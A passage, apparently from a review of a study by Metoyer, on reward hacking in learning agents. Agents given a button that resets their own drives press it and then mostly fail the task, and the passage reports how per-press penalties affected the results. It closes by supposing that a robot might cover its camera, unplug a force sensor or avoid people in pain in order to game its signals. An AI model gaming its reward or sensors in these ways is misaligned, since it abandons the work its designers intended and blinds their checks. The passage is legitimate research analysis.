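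Even so, only 2 of 80 agents with the button solved the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, the figures were 0 of 20 and 20 of 20. The agents' choices stayed close to random and showed no clever strategy for exploiting the button, which suggests that easy relief prevented them from learning what the task required. In one comparison, 11 of 20 agents with no drives succeeded, compared with 1 of 20 agents with a drive they could reset.

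Metoyer worked alone and used two small tasks, but registered the predictions in advance and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed. The results are fairly strong evidence that limiting the size of a reward does not protect it when an agent learns by trial and error. An agent with a good world model might avoid the failure, because it could calculate that finishing the task yields more reward. It would probably still use the button, since the best strategy in Metoyer's calculations was to press it once or twice and then solve the task.

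LeCun's ban on changing the intrinsic cost would not prevent this, since the button changes only the needs, not the formula. A penalty of 0.1 per press restored performance on the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01, 17 of 20 agents still failed. Metoyer could set a penalty because there was only one button and its location was known. A robot that plans in the real world might cover its camera, unplug a force sensor or avoid the rooms where people are in pain, and its designers would have to anticipate each of these actions.
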